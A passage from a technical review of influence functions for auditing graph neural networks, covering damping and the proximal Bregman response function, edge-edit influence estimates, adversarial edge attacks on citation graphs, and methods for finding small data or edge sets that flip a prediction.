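Damping means adding a positive number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, as Basu and colleagues did on Iris. It is equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$ to the training objective, where $\theta_s$ is the set of trained weights. The damped formula therefore estimates the result of fine-tuning that starts from the trained weights and penalizes movement away from them.

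The two-weight example shows how much $\lambda$ can affect the answer. Fine-tuning without damping raised the audited node's score by 0.061.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Influence estimate of the rise | Actual rise after damped fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 1.045 | 0.061 |

The estimate is close to the damped result when damping is strong, but that result is then well below 0.061. Weakening the damping brings the damped result close to 0.061 but makes the estimate far too large. The edited features push the weights slightly in a direction where the loss on the original data is flat. The influence formula uses the curvature from the original data, so only $\lambda$ limits the estimated movement in that direction.

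Deleting a label removes a gradient that lies only in directions where that label's loss has curvature. An edge edit can change the features and push the weights in other directions. Linearisation may therefore produce larger errors for edge edits than Bae and colleagues measured for deleted training examples.

Early stopping can even reverse the sign of an edit's apparent effect. Suppose a model has one weight and a squared-error loss with its minimum at 1, but training stops at 0.8. An edit to the data moves the minimum to 0.95. Continued training on the edited data raises the weight by 0.15, although the edit lowered the optimal weight by 0.05. An auditor would want to exclude the effect of the extra training.

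Bae and colleagues do this by replacing the original training loss with a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the trained model. The measure is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new outputs and its linear approximation around the old ones. It is zero at the trained weights, so 0.8 becomes the starting minimum and the edit moves the minimum to 0.75. They call the resulting weights, with damping included, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

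To test this interpretation, they compared influence estimates on MNIST with three measures of the actual effect of removing a random training image. The table gives Spearman correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from the original starting weights | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
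| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The same estimates were useless for predicting retraining from scratch but ranked the PBRF effects well in most networks. Bae and colleagues found that the first three sources in the table of disagreements accounted for most of the difference across their tasks. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what people usually want to know, and are not inherently fragile.

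This explains the low correlations well, but it helps an auditor only if the PBRF is relevant to the decision. If the auditor wants to know which training examples support the current model, the PBRF is useful because it removes the effects of random starts and extra training. If the payment company will retrain from scratch after deleting a link, the PBRF can differ from the result. The auditor would then want the average change in the margin over many random starts, or the share of starts in which the prediction flips.

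Bae and colleagues also found that removing more training examples sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. One label is a far larger share of Cora's training data than one image is of MNIST's, so their results for removing one example are not directly comparable to an audit of Cora.

### Adapting the response function to edge edits

Heo and colleagues adapted the PBRF to graphs. Let $A$ be the original graph and $A'$ the graph after one edge edit. For labelled node $k$, let $h_k(\theta,A)$ be the network's class scores and $\ell_k(\theta,A)$ its loss. With $n$ labelled nodes, the new objective is

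$$\frac1n\sum_k D_k(\theta)+\frac1n\sum_k\big[\ell_k(\theta,A')-\ell_k(\theta,A)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

The first sum is the Bregman divergence between the new outputs and the trained model's outputs, both on the original graph. The second subtracts each node's loss on the original graph and adds its loss on the edited one. The last term is the damping.

To see how this differs from ordinary training, write out the divergence. Let $r_k$ be the derivative of node $k$'s loss with respect to its class scores at the trained weights. For cross-entropy, this is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Then

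$$D_k(\theta)=\ell_k(\theta,A)-\ell_k(\theta_s,A)-r_k\cdot\big(h_k(\theta,A)-h_k(\theta_s,A)\big).$$

The losses $\ell_k(\theta,A)$ cancel when this goes into the objective. Apart from constants, what remains is

$$\frac1n\sum_k\big[\ell_k(\theta,A')-r_k\cdot h_k(\theta,A)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

This is the ordinary loss on the edited graph plus two corrections. The term with $r_k$ cancels any gradient left over from unfinished training, and the damping term keeps the weights close to $\theta_s$. If the network fits every label perfectly, $r_k$ is zero and the objective reduces to damped fine-tuning.

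### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Linearising this objective replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Let $J_k$ hold the derivatives of node $k$'s class scores with respect to the weights, and let $C_k$ hold the second derivatives of its loss with respect to those scores. The Gauss–Newton matrix is

$$G=\frac1n\sum_k J_k^\top C_k J_k.$$

The full Hessian also contains a term for how the class scores curve as the weights change, multiplied by the leftover errors $r_k$. This extra term can make the Hessian indefinite. In the two-layer example at (0.5, 0.5), the full Hessian splits into

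$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.5\\-0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}+(-0.75)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix on the right is $G$, and −0.75 is the output, 0.25, minus its target, 1. This $G$ has no negative curvature, and the same holds whenever the loss is convex in the class scores, as cross-entropy is. Any positive damping therefore makes $G+\lambda I$ invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out, in work on language models, that the damped formula then gives the exact influence for the PBRF, but it is still only a first-order estimate of the effect of a complete edit.

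For an SGC, the class scores are linear in the weights, so the extra term is zero and $G$ equals the Hessian of the unpenalised loss. For the GCN with 16 hidden units, at least 22,200 of the 23,040 eigenvalues of $G$ are zero without damping, so the choice of $\lambda$ matters.

### One formula for deletion and insertion

Let $g$ be the sum of the changes in the labelled nodes' loss gradients, computed at the trained weights as in the linear case. For an edit to the edge between $a$ and $b$, the estimated change in the target's margin is

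$$\Delta M_v\approx-\frac1n\nabla_\theta M_v^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g\;+\;s\left(\frac{\partial M_v}{\partial A_{ab}}+\frac{\partial M_v}{\partial A_{ba}}\right),$$

where $s$ is −1 for a deletion and +1 for an insertion. (Heo and colleagues write the formula for any differentiable quantity, of which the margin is one.)

The first term estimates the retraining effect. It works for both kinds of edit because $g$ compares the original graph with whichever edited graph the auditor chooses. The second term is the ordinary derivative with the weights held fixed. GIF, Wu and colleagues' influence formula for removing data from graph networks, lacks this second term.

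An auditor needs to solve only one linear system per target, but must still compute $g$ on the edited graph for each edit. This takes far less computation than retraining, though scanning millions of possible insertions would still be slow.

The auditor has to construct the edited graph anyway, so it makes sense to replace the second term with an exact run of the network at fixed weights. In the fraud example, the derivative estimated less than two-thirds of the effect of deleting the link to the obscure partner. The exact run removes that error but leaves any error in the retraining term.

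More layers also increase the number of edges that can affect training. If every node has four links and there are no short loops, 242 nodes are within four steps of a given edge, compared with 26 within two steps. At Cora's labelling rate, about 13 of the 242 have labels, so almost every edge edit has some retraining effect in a four-layer GCN.

### Results on a four-layer GCN

Heo and colleagues tested their formula on GCNs and two other kinds of graph network, using five datasets. Their main comparison used a four-layer GCN on Cora and measured three quantities:

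- **Validation loss**, the average cross-entropy on the validation nodes.
- **Over-squashing**, which concerns how much information from distant nodes survives repeated averaging. They measured how much each node's output changed when they set the features of nodes exactly four steps away to zero.
- **Dirichlet energy**, the average squared distance between the outputs of linked nodes. A low value means that repeated averaging has made neighbouring nodes nearly identical.

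The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of single edge edits. GIF covers only deletions, while the results for the new method include insertions.

| Quantity | GIF | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Over-squashing | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Dirichlet energy | 0.14 | 0.95 |

The fixed-weight and retraining effects were similar in size but almost uncorrelated (−0.07 for validation loss, 0.01 for over-squashing and −0.09 for Dirichlet energy), so an estimate of one cannot replace an estimate of the other.

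Leaving out the fixed-weight effect explains only part of GIF's poor results. If two uncorrelated effects have equal variance, a perfect estimate of one still has a correlation of about 0.71 with their sum. GIF's correlations are well below this, so it probably also estimated the retraining effect poorly.

### Different definitions of the actual effect

The two columns of correlations use different definitions of the actual effect. To test GIF, Heo and colleagues retrained the network with the ordinary loss on the edited graph, from the same starting weights as the original model. To test their own method, they started from the trained weights and minimised the PBRF objective. The value of 0.95 therefore shows that the formula accurately predicts fine-tuning on that objective, but does not measure agreement with retraining from scratch.

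This difference could account for much of GIF's disadvantage. When Bae and colleagues changed only the definition of the actual effect, the Spearman correlation for a multilayer perceptron rose from 0.01 to 0.99. A fair comparison would test both formulas against both kinds of retraining. Adding the fixed-weight term to GIF would also separate the benefit of that term from that of the new curvature matrix.

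The new method's high correlations are still useful evidence that the first-order approximation works for individual edge edits, including insertions. This was not guaranteed, because the approximation can fail badly when an edit pushes the weights in a previously flat direction. But the three quantities are averages or totals over many nodes, so the results give little evidence of how accurately the method would predict one node's margin.

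GIF had looked much better in tests by Wu and colleagues. After they deleted 5% of Cora's edges, a GCN updated with GIF had an F1 score of 0.8218, compared with 0.8210 for a retrained one. On CiteSeer, the scores were 0.6925 with GIF and 0.7318 with retraining. Wu and colleagues trained on 90% of the nodes, so each prediction depended less on any particular label than in the usual Cora task. Similar F1 scores are also weak evidence of accurate estimates if deleting the edges barely changes F1. In experiments by Heo and colleagues, random deletions changed accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 81.1%.

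### Choosing edges that change accuracy

Attacks are a more practical test because they measure whether editing the selected edges lowers accuracy. Heo and colleagues compared their method with GIF and two established attacks, DICE and PRBCD. Their method chose edits by their estimated effect on validation loss. DICE deletes links within classes and inserts links between classes, and PRBCD uses gradients to search for damaging edits. The table gives test accuracy after changes equal to 5% of the original edges.

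| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| GIF | 80.6% | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| DICE | 80.0% | 68.1% | 73.5% |
| PRBCD | 78.7% | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| New method | 78.4% | 65.1% | 69.9% |

The new method clearly did more damage than GIF. Its advantage over PRBCD on Cora was only 0.3 percentage points, smaller than the reported spreads of ±0.8 points for the new method and ±0.9 for PRBCD, so the two attacks were about equally effective there. The difference was larger on CiteSeer. Choosing edits by over-squashing or Dirichlet energy did much less damage, leaving Cora's accuracy at 80.6% and 80.8%. An accurate estimate of how an edge affects information flow may therefore be of little use for finding edges that affect predictions.

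Heo and colleagues also used the method to improve accuracy, choosing edits that should lower the validation loss. On Cora, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1%, while edits chosen with GIF gave 80.9%. On CiteSeer, the new method's gain of 0.3 points was smaller than the reported spread. Across six datasets, inserting links between nodes of the same class helped more on average than inserting links between classes, and the reverse was true for deletions.

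GIF's attack is surprisingly weak, given that *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* used essentially the same formula to lower a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.1% to 72.8%, also with 5% of edges. The most important difference is probably the model used to choose the edges. The stronger attack used an SGC, whose penalised loss is convex, whereas Heo and colleagues applied GIF to a nonlinear network, where its convexity assumption fails.

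The experiments also differed in the edits they allowed. The stronger attack used only deletions, while Heo and colleagues also considered insertions for methods that could use them. The unedited GCNs had similar accuracy on Cora, but on PubMed one started at 79.8% and the other at 75.6%, so the training settings were not identical. DICE lowered accuracy on Cora to 80.0% in both studies, even though one restricted it to deletions. This suggests that the large gap between the influence attacks did not arise simply because one GCN was much easier to attack.

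The SGC-based attack also did more damage on Cora than the new method, which had direct access to the nonlinear network. The results come from different settings, so they don't support a firm ranking, but accurate influence estimates from a less realistic model may be better for finding important edges than inaccurate estimates from a realistic one. An auditor could take candidate edges from both methods and check them by retraining the GCN. Both attacks add up estimates for single edits and so ignore interactions between edits, a limitation Heo and colleagues acknowledge.

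### A controlled evaluation in language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by removing groups of training examples whose role they could check. They trained language models similar to GPT-2 on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of text. Their experiment addresses the problem that an example can have a high influence score without being relevant to the behaviour in question. They did not test graph networks, but a graph audit shares this problem.

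They chose four grammatical patterns, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each pattern or fact, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the relevant sentences. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the other model got wrong. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

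The check on learning proved necessary because without it, the researchers might have blamed the influence functions for missing sentences that the model did not depend on. Removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy on one grammatical pattern from 86% to 54% in the largest model, but accuracy on facts by only three or four percentage points. Only 261 facts from the Wikipedia model and 52 from the model trained on other text qualified for the influence test.

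On average, the removed sentences had higher influence than the rest of the text, but the top of the ranking was less consistent. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the easiest grammatical pattern. For "himself" and similar words, the best share was 30%, while a simple keyword search found relevant sentences every time. For facts, the best shares were 35% and 26%.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, and 19% mentioned both. A similar problem could arise in a payment network if an audit ranked links to generally suspicious accounts above the link that determines the prediction.

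The study also supports using the margin. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version. This difference is analogous to the margin between the predicted class and its rival. For two of the grammatical patterns, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training data.

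They compared three ways of approximating the curvature. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with a separate block for each layer, worked best on grammar and came close to the best method on facts. GradSim, which ignores curvature and compares gradients directly, was the weakest overall. They used only one random seed, so they could not measure how much the rankings vary between training runs.

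The same design would work on a graph. A researcher could remove a group of edges, retrain, select the nodes whose predictions flipped, and check whether the audit had ranked those edges highly. Graph networks are small enough to repeat the test with many random starts. Wu and colleagues retrained a GCN on Cora in 6.33 seconds, and at that speed 100 runs with the edges and 100 without them would take about 21 minutes.

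## From single influences to small sets that flip a prediction

An influence audit scores changes one at a time, but a prediction can depend on several links or labels together. The usual way to get from single scores to a flipping set has three steps:

1. Estimate the effect of each change on the target's margin and sort the changes, with the most damaging first.
2. Add up the estimates from the top of the list until the predicted margin is negative.
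3. Make all of those changes together, retrain if the weights may respond, and recompute the margin.

The last step rules out false alarms, because a negative recomputed margin proves that the set flips the prediction. The set may not be the smallest one, and a flipping set may exist even if the search finds none. The first two steps assume that the effects are additive and that the ranking stays the same after the first change. Label changes in label propagation meet both assumptions exactly, but edge edits and retrained models generally do not.

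### Redundant edges and edges in series

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the weights of two edges, both present and therefore equal to 1, and suppose a node's score is

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The input to the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero and $f$ is 1. Small changes in either weight leave the input negative, so both edges have zero influence. Deleting one edge raises the input to 0, and $f$ is still 1. Deleting both raises it to 1, and $f$ falls to 0. If the prediction flips when $f$ falls below 0.5, the two edges form a flipping set. Influence scores miss this set, and so would exact tests that delete one edge at a time.

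The opposite error occurs when two edges lie on the same route. Suppose that, with degrees held fixed, the suspicious account's margin is $0.5 + x_1x_2$, where the first edge links it to a broker and the second links the broker to a known fraudster. Deleting either edge breaks the route and lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.5. Deleting the other edge as well changes nothing, but the two estimates sum to −2, which wrongly predicts a flip.

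| Score | Estimate for each edge | Exact effect of each edge | Sum of estimates | Exact effect of deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $0.5+x_1x_2$ | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A second-order approximation corrects the second case. The mixed derivative of $x_1x_2$ is 1, and adding it to the sum of −2 gives the exact effect, −1. The approximation doesn't help in the first case, where the score is constant around the current graph and every derivative is zero. Averaging the gradient while both edges fade out together works there. The slope for each edge is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so each edge gets 0.5 and the sum has the right size. But the auditor has to know which two edges to fade out.

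### Finding a small share of data that reverses a conclusion

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a few households are responsible for a study's result. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a method for finding a small share of the data whose removal reverses a conclusion, such as the sign of an effect. Trying every set is impractical because there are more than a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, and testing them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

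They give each observation $n$ a weight $w_n$, currently 1, and treat the quantity of interest $\phi$ as a function of all $N$ weights. If $\psi_n$ is the derivative of $\phi$ with respect to $w_n$, then

$$\phi(w) \approx \phi(1,\dots,1) + \sum_{n=1}^N (w_n - 1)\,\psi_n.$$

Each $\psi_n$ is Hampel's influence function evaluated at the observed data, divided by $N$. Removing observation $n$ sets its weight to 0 and changes the estimate by $-\psi_n$. To lower $\phi$, one therefore removes the observations with the largest $\psi_n$ until the predicted change is large enough. This takes one run of the original analysis, $N$ quick calculations and a sort. If $\phi$ is a node's margin, the same procedure finds a candidate set of training labels to remove.

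One of their examples is a microcredit trial in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The method predicted that removing one particular household would raise the estimate by 4.95, to 0.40, and re-running the regression without it gave 0.4. Removing 15 households gave an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. In one set of regressions from a study of a Medicaid lottery in Oregon, they predicted 21 changes in sign or significance, and re-running the regressions confirmed 19.

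An estimate can be this sensitive without outliers or a faulty model. If the influences follow a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1% of observations shifts the estimate by about 0.027 times a noise level $\sigma$, however large the dataset is. The standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt N$, shrinks as data accumulate, so with 16,500 observations the shift is more than three standard errors. This sensitivity also differs from Hampel's gross-error sensitivity, which allows an observation to take any value. Broderick and colleagues only remove observations, so a regression can have infinite gross-error sensitivity and still pass their test.

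Their error bound covers all sets that contain at most a share $\alpha$ of the data. For smooth, well-conditioned problems and small enough $\alpha$, there are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that

$$\text{error of the approximation} \le C_1\,\alpha, \qquad \text{change in } \phi \le C_2\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

Quartering $\alpha$ therefore quarters the bound on the error but only halves the bound on the change. But the actual change can be much smaller than its bound, so the theorem does not guarantee a small relative error. Broderick and colleagues do not expect the constants to be useful in practice, and note that the theorem may require $\alpha$ below $1/N$, which is less than one observation. On Cora, a single label is 0.7% of the training labels.

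The change found by re-running the analysis without a chosen set of observations is an exact lower bound on the largest change that removing any set of that size can cause, but it gives no upper bound.

### How observations mask each other

In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested this method and several alternatives on ordinary linear regression. They looked for cases where removing at most 1% of the data flips the sign of a coefficient but a method does not detect it. They count a failure without a re-run when the predicted change is too small to flip the sign, and a failure with a re-run when the sign stays the same after the analyst removes the suggested observations and refits the model.

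A small regression through the origin shows the difference. Suppose ten points at $(1,-1)$ have a slope of −1, and two more points lie at $(100,100)$. The slope for all twelve is 0.999. Removing one of the distant points lowers it only to 0.998, because the other keeps the slope close to 1. Removing both gives −1. The sum of the two exact single effects is only −0.002, so an analyst relying on it would conclude that the sign is secure. However, the two distant points have the most negative effects, so removing the top two points in the ranking and refitting would reveal the reversal. An auditor should therefore recompute the margin as more of the top-ranked items are removed, even if the estimates never predict a flip.

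In harder cases, the ranking itself is wrong. The table shows whether each of three methods found a set whose removal reversed the sign when the model was re-run. The first method sums influence estimates. The second sums the exact effects of single removals. The third removes the observation with the largest exact effect, refits the model and scores the remaining observations again.

| Data | Coefficient before and after removal | Influence sum | Sum of exact effects | Rescoring |
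|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 extreme point among 1,001 | about 1, about −1 | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Separate cluster of 10 among 1,010 | 0.52, −0.99 | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Cluster of 10, with little variation in the rest | 7.40, −1.04 | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Gene activity, 172 of 65,539 cells | 0.536, −0.003 | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| House prices, 3 of 340 houses | 207.78, −6.66 | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
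| Sparrow measurements, 1 of about 130 birds | −0.69, 0.399 | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

The influence estimate for an observation is the product of its residual and a term related to its leverage. The extreme point in the first row pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its residual almost vanishes, making its estimated influence smaller than that of ordinary points. Calculating its exact effect fixes this. For a cluster, even the exact effects of single points fail because the remaining members hold the line in place when one is removed, as in the small example. Removing one member makes the others more influential, so rescoring can detect them.

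Rescoring with exact effects was the only method that passed every test, including tests of two more elaborate methods designed for linear regression. On simulated data with 75,000 observations and 50 features, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the influence sum. Rescoring also correctly gives seven deletions for the earlier label propagation node with twelve neighbours.

Huang and colleagues found that rescoring fails only in artificial examples. But it would have trouble with the two redundant edges, because deleting either one alone has no effect, so the scores would not lead the search to pick either one first. This arrangement is less artificial in a graph network than in a linear regression, because every ReLU is flat for negative inputs.

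### Amplification and cancellation

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived the interaction between two removals in linear regression. Let $E_i$ be the exact effect on a prediction of removing observation $i$ alone, and let $h_i$ be its leverage. The cross-leverage $h_{ij}$ measures how much the fitted value at one observation depends on the label of the other. The effect of removing both is

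$$E_{ij} = \frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(E_i+E_j) + h_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j) - h_{ij}^2},$$

where $c_{ij}$ combines the features of each observation with the residual of the other. If the cross-leverage is zero, the effects add up exactly. Otherwise, the smaller denominator amplifies the joint effect, while $c_{ij}$ can have the opposite sign and cancel part of it. An observation that appears useful to remove on its own can therefore make a set less effective.

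Amplification is strongest for near-copies. If two identical observations each have a leverage of 0.45, removing both has $2(1-0.45)/(1-0.9) = 11$ times the effect of removing one. Near-copies are likely in an SGC because two labelled accounts with the same trading partners can have almost the same averaged features. The formula is exact only for squared error, but the same mechanism applies to logistic regression, because when one of the accounts is removed, the other still pulls the weights in the same direction.

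The sum of separate Newton steps, discussed earlier for linear graph models, corrects for each observation's own leverage but omits the interaction term $h_{ij}$. Hu and colleagues found that rescoring after each removal captures much of this interaction and also helps with classification and nonlinear networks. Rescoring is also feasible for a small graph. Wu and colleagues reported that retraining a GCN on Cora took 6.33 seconds, so retraining without each of 140 labels in turn would take about 15 minutes per round.

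### Training points that flip one prediction

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) applied the sorting method to individual predictions. They sorted text into two classes using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Their basic algorithm estimates how removing each training example would change a test example's predicted probability, sorts the estimates, and adds them up until the total would move the probability across the decision threshold.

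A second algorithm tries to shrink the resulting set. It approximates the model's weights after removing the set, recalculates the influences of the set's members at those weights, and looks for a smaller subset that would still flip the prediction. It repeats this until it finds no smaller subset, which took 2.3 passes on average. The table gives results for models that used word counts as features.

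| Task | Set found | Prediction flipped after retraining | Mean set size, basic algorithm | Mean set size, repeated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| Tweet sentiment | 99% | 91% | 345 | 177 |

The percentages are for the repeated algorithm and are shares of all test examples. When the algorithm found a set, removing it nearly always flipped the prediction, though less reliably with features from the language model BERT. For tweets, it found a set for 90% of examples but flipped the prediction for only 68%, so about a quarter of the proposed sets failed.

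The large reductions in size show that the first set was often far from minimal, and the second may not be minimal either. For many test examples, the sets contained only tens of training examples. Removing a single training review flipped the prediction for one film review, even though the two reviews had little in common beyond words such as "sex" and "drugs". Removing a small set also flipped some confident predictions, so the predicted probability was not a full measure of how fragile a prediction was.

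Because the probability saturates, using it instead of the margin may have made the initial sets unnecessarily large. At a margin of 4, the estimated changes in the margin would have to add up to about 27 before the linear estimate of the probability fell to 0.5, although a fall of 4 is enough to flip the prediction. This may also help explain why the algorithm found so few sets for the essays, since it reports no set when the influences are too small to reach the threshold.

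### Why random sets are an easier test

For edge edits, researchers have mainly tested the estimates' accuracy on randomly chosen sets. Heo and colleagues inserted 10, 20 or 100 edges into Cora at once and compared the estimated and actual changes in a four-layer GCN's validation loss. Accuracy fell as the sets grew, but the correlation was still 0.84 for 100 insertions. As in their single-edge tests, they obtained the actual change by fine-tuning the model on the proximal objective rather than retraining it from scratch.

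Their estimate for a set also includes some interactions between edges that an auditor would miss by scoring each one separately. The fixed-weight part adds up derivatives, but the retraining part computes the labelled nodes' gradients on the graph that contains all the insertions.

*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* reports a similar test with an SGC. The researchers deleted between 2 and 350 edges from Cora at once, using 5,000 random sets of each size. The estimates became less accurate for these groups and tended to underestimate their influence.

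A high correlation in such tests is little evidence that the estimate for the worst set is accurate, because random sets rarely contain the combinations that make the estimates wrong. Suppose two of Cora's 5,429 edges are redundant in the way described above. A random set of 100 edges contains both about once in 3,000 draws, so only one or two of 5,000 such sets would reveal the interaction. The correlation would hardly change even if the estimates for those one or two sets were completely wrong.

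Sorting edges by estimated effect also tends to move overestimated edges up the ranking and underestimated ones down, so errors cancel less among the top edges than in a random set. Hu and colleagues show that even in linear regression, estimates that correlate well with the exact effects can miss the most influential observation.

Correlation also ignores scale. Estimates that are all half the true size correlate perfectly with the exact effects, but an auditor who added them up would stop too late and report too large a set. A test of flipping sets should compare the size of the set found with the size of the smallest set that flips the prediction.

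### Adding interactions to the influence function

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term to the estimate for a set. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest as a function of the weights, and let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$. The ordinary influence function predicts that removing point $i$ from $N$ training points shifts the weights by $u_i/N$. If $u_S$ is the sum of these vectors over a set $S$, the new estimate is

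$$\frac1N \nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S,$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second contains a product for every pair of points, which is large when both points move the weights in directions that affect $f$ similarly.

For example, let $f$ be the square of a single weight, currently 1, and suppose each of two removals raises that weight by 1. Removing both raises $f$ from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The first-order estimates add up to 4, and the second term supplies the other 4.

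The new method was tested on six combinations of datasets and models, including logistic regression and image classifiers, using groups of training examples deliberately chosen to be similar. Its estimates had a higher rank correlation with the effects of retraining in all six, by up to 0.67. When the method was used to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the average score across seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random data and 57.3 for data chosen by the ordinary sum of influences. The ordinary sum tends to select many similar examples that contribute little beyond the first few.

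The experiments used the loss or likelihood as $f$, and the benefit may not carry over to an audit of margins. In an SGC the margin is linear in the weights, so $H_f$ is zero and the new term disappears. Training labels still interact, because removing one changes the curvature of the training loss, which changes how far the weights move when another is removed. The new formula adds up the separate weight changes, so it does not include this effect. In a nonlinear GCN the margin has curvature, but a Gauss–Newton approximation of $H_f$ would again be zero, because the margin is linear in the network's class scores.

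The method also only covers training points. For edges, the corresponding correction would be the mixed derivative used above for two edges in series.

### Comparing rankings with exhaustive search

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), an early graph study, compared a gradient ranking with exhaustive search, but only for single deletions. It attacked a GCN with fixed weights by deleting one edge within two steps of each target. The table gives accuracy after deleting the edge chosen by gradient and after trying every permitted deletion. The Finance dataset is a network of buyers, sellers and credit cards, in which the model identifies abnormal transactions.

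| Dataset | No deletion | Chosen by gradient | Exhaustive search | Share of possible fall achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.60% | 63.00% | 62.50% | 95% |
| Cora | 81.00% | 71.30% | 70.70% | 94% |
| Pubmed | 79.90% | 72.40% | 71.80% | 93% |
| Finance | 88.67% | 86.33% | 85.22% | 68% |

On the citation networks, the gradient missed few of the possible flips. On Finance, which most resembles the payment network, it found about 19 of 28. The gradient also did worse when the task was to classify whole graphs. The researchers suggest that combining all the nodes into one output makes the gradients of different edges look alike.

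Two-edge changes would have reduced the GCN's accuracy to 60% or lower, but the study does not report how many of those pairs a gradient ranking would have found. The strong results for single deletions therefore do not show how well rankings find larger sets that flip a prediction.

Counterfactual explanation methods address this problem more directly because they look for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the prediction. CF-GNNExplainer, described in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), searches for a small set of edge deletions. It keeps the trained model fixed, multiplies the adjacency matrix by a matrix of adjustable values, and uses gradients to find values that flip the prediction while removing few edges.

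Unlike a single ranking, this search recalculates the gradient as the edge weights fall. With the two redundant edges, the gradient becomes useful once their combined weight drops below 1. A search that starts with both edges at full weight would still get no useful gradient from the score, so the result depends on the starting weights and on how strongly the method penalises keeping edges. The method's explanations were small in experiments, but a gradient search does not prove that no smaller set exists.

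Zhang and colleagues note that most counterfactual methods still consider only deletions. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) introduces XPlore, which extends CF-GNNExplainer's approach to insertions and changes in node features.

*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) searches all combinations of up to two deletions and two insertions, but only for graph classification. It omits the corresponding baseline for node classification because random edits near a target node are likely to change its prediction. That is a reasonable objection to using random edits as a competitor, but without the baseline, the study doesn't check whether its node explanations are minimal. No published work appears to compare influence-ranked edge sets with the smallest sets that flip the predictions for individual nodes.

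Exhaustive search is possible when there are few candidates. *RACE* (2026) studies graphs with several types of relation, such as a payment network with bank transfers, card payments and shared addresses, and deletes all edges of a type at once. With $K$ types there are $2^K$ combinations, and the method tests them from smallest to largest with the trained model fixed. It either finds the smallest combination whose deletion flips the prediction or shows that none does. This took 0.1 seconds for three types and 10.3 seconds for ten. The guarantee does not extend to individual edges, since the smallest combination of types may contain hundreds of edges even when deleting a single edge would flip the prediction.

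Exhaustive search is practical for small sets of edge deletions. In the earlier example of a graph with four links per node, 52 edges can affect the target of a two-layer GCN when the weights are fixed. These edges form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 triples, so testing every set of up to three deletions takes about six minutes at 15 milliseconds per run. This search would find the two redundant edges. If no set flipped the prediction, it would certify the prediction against the deletion of up to three edges.

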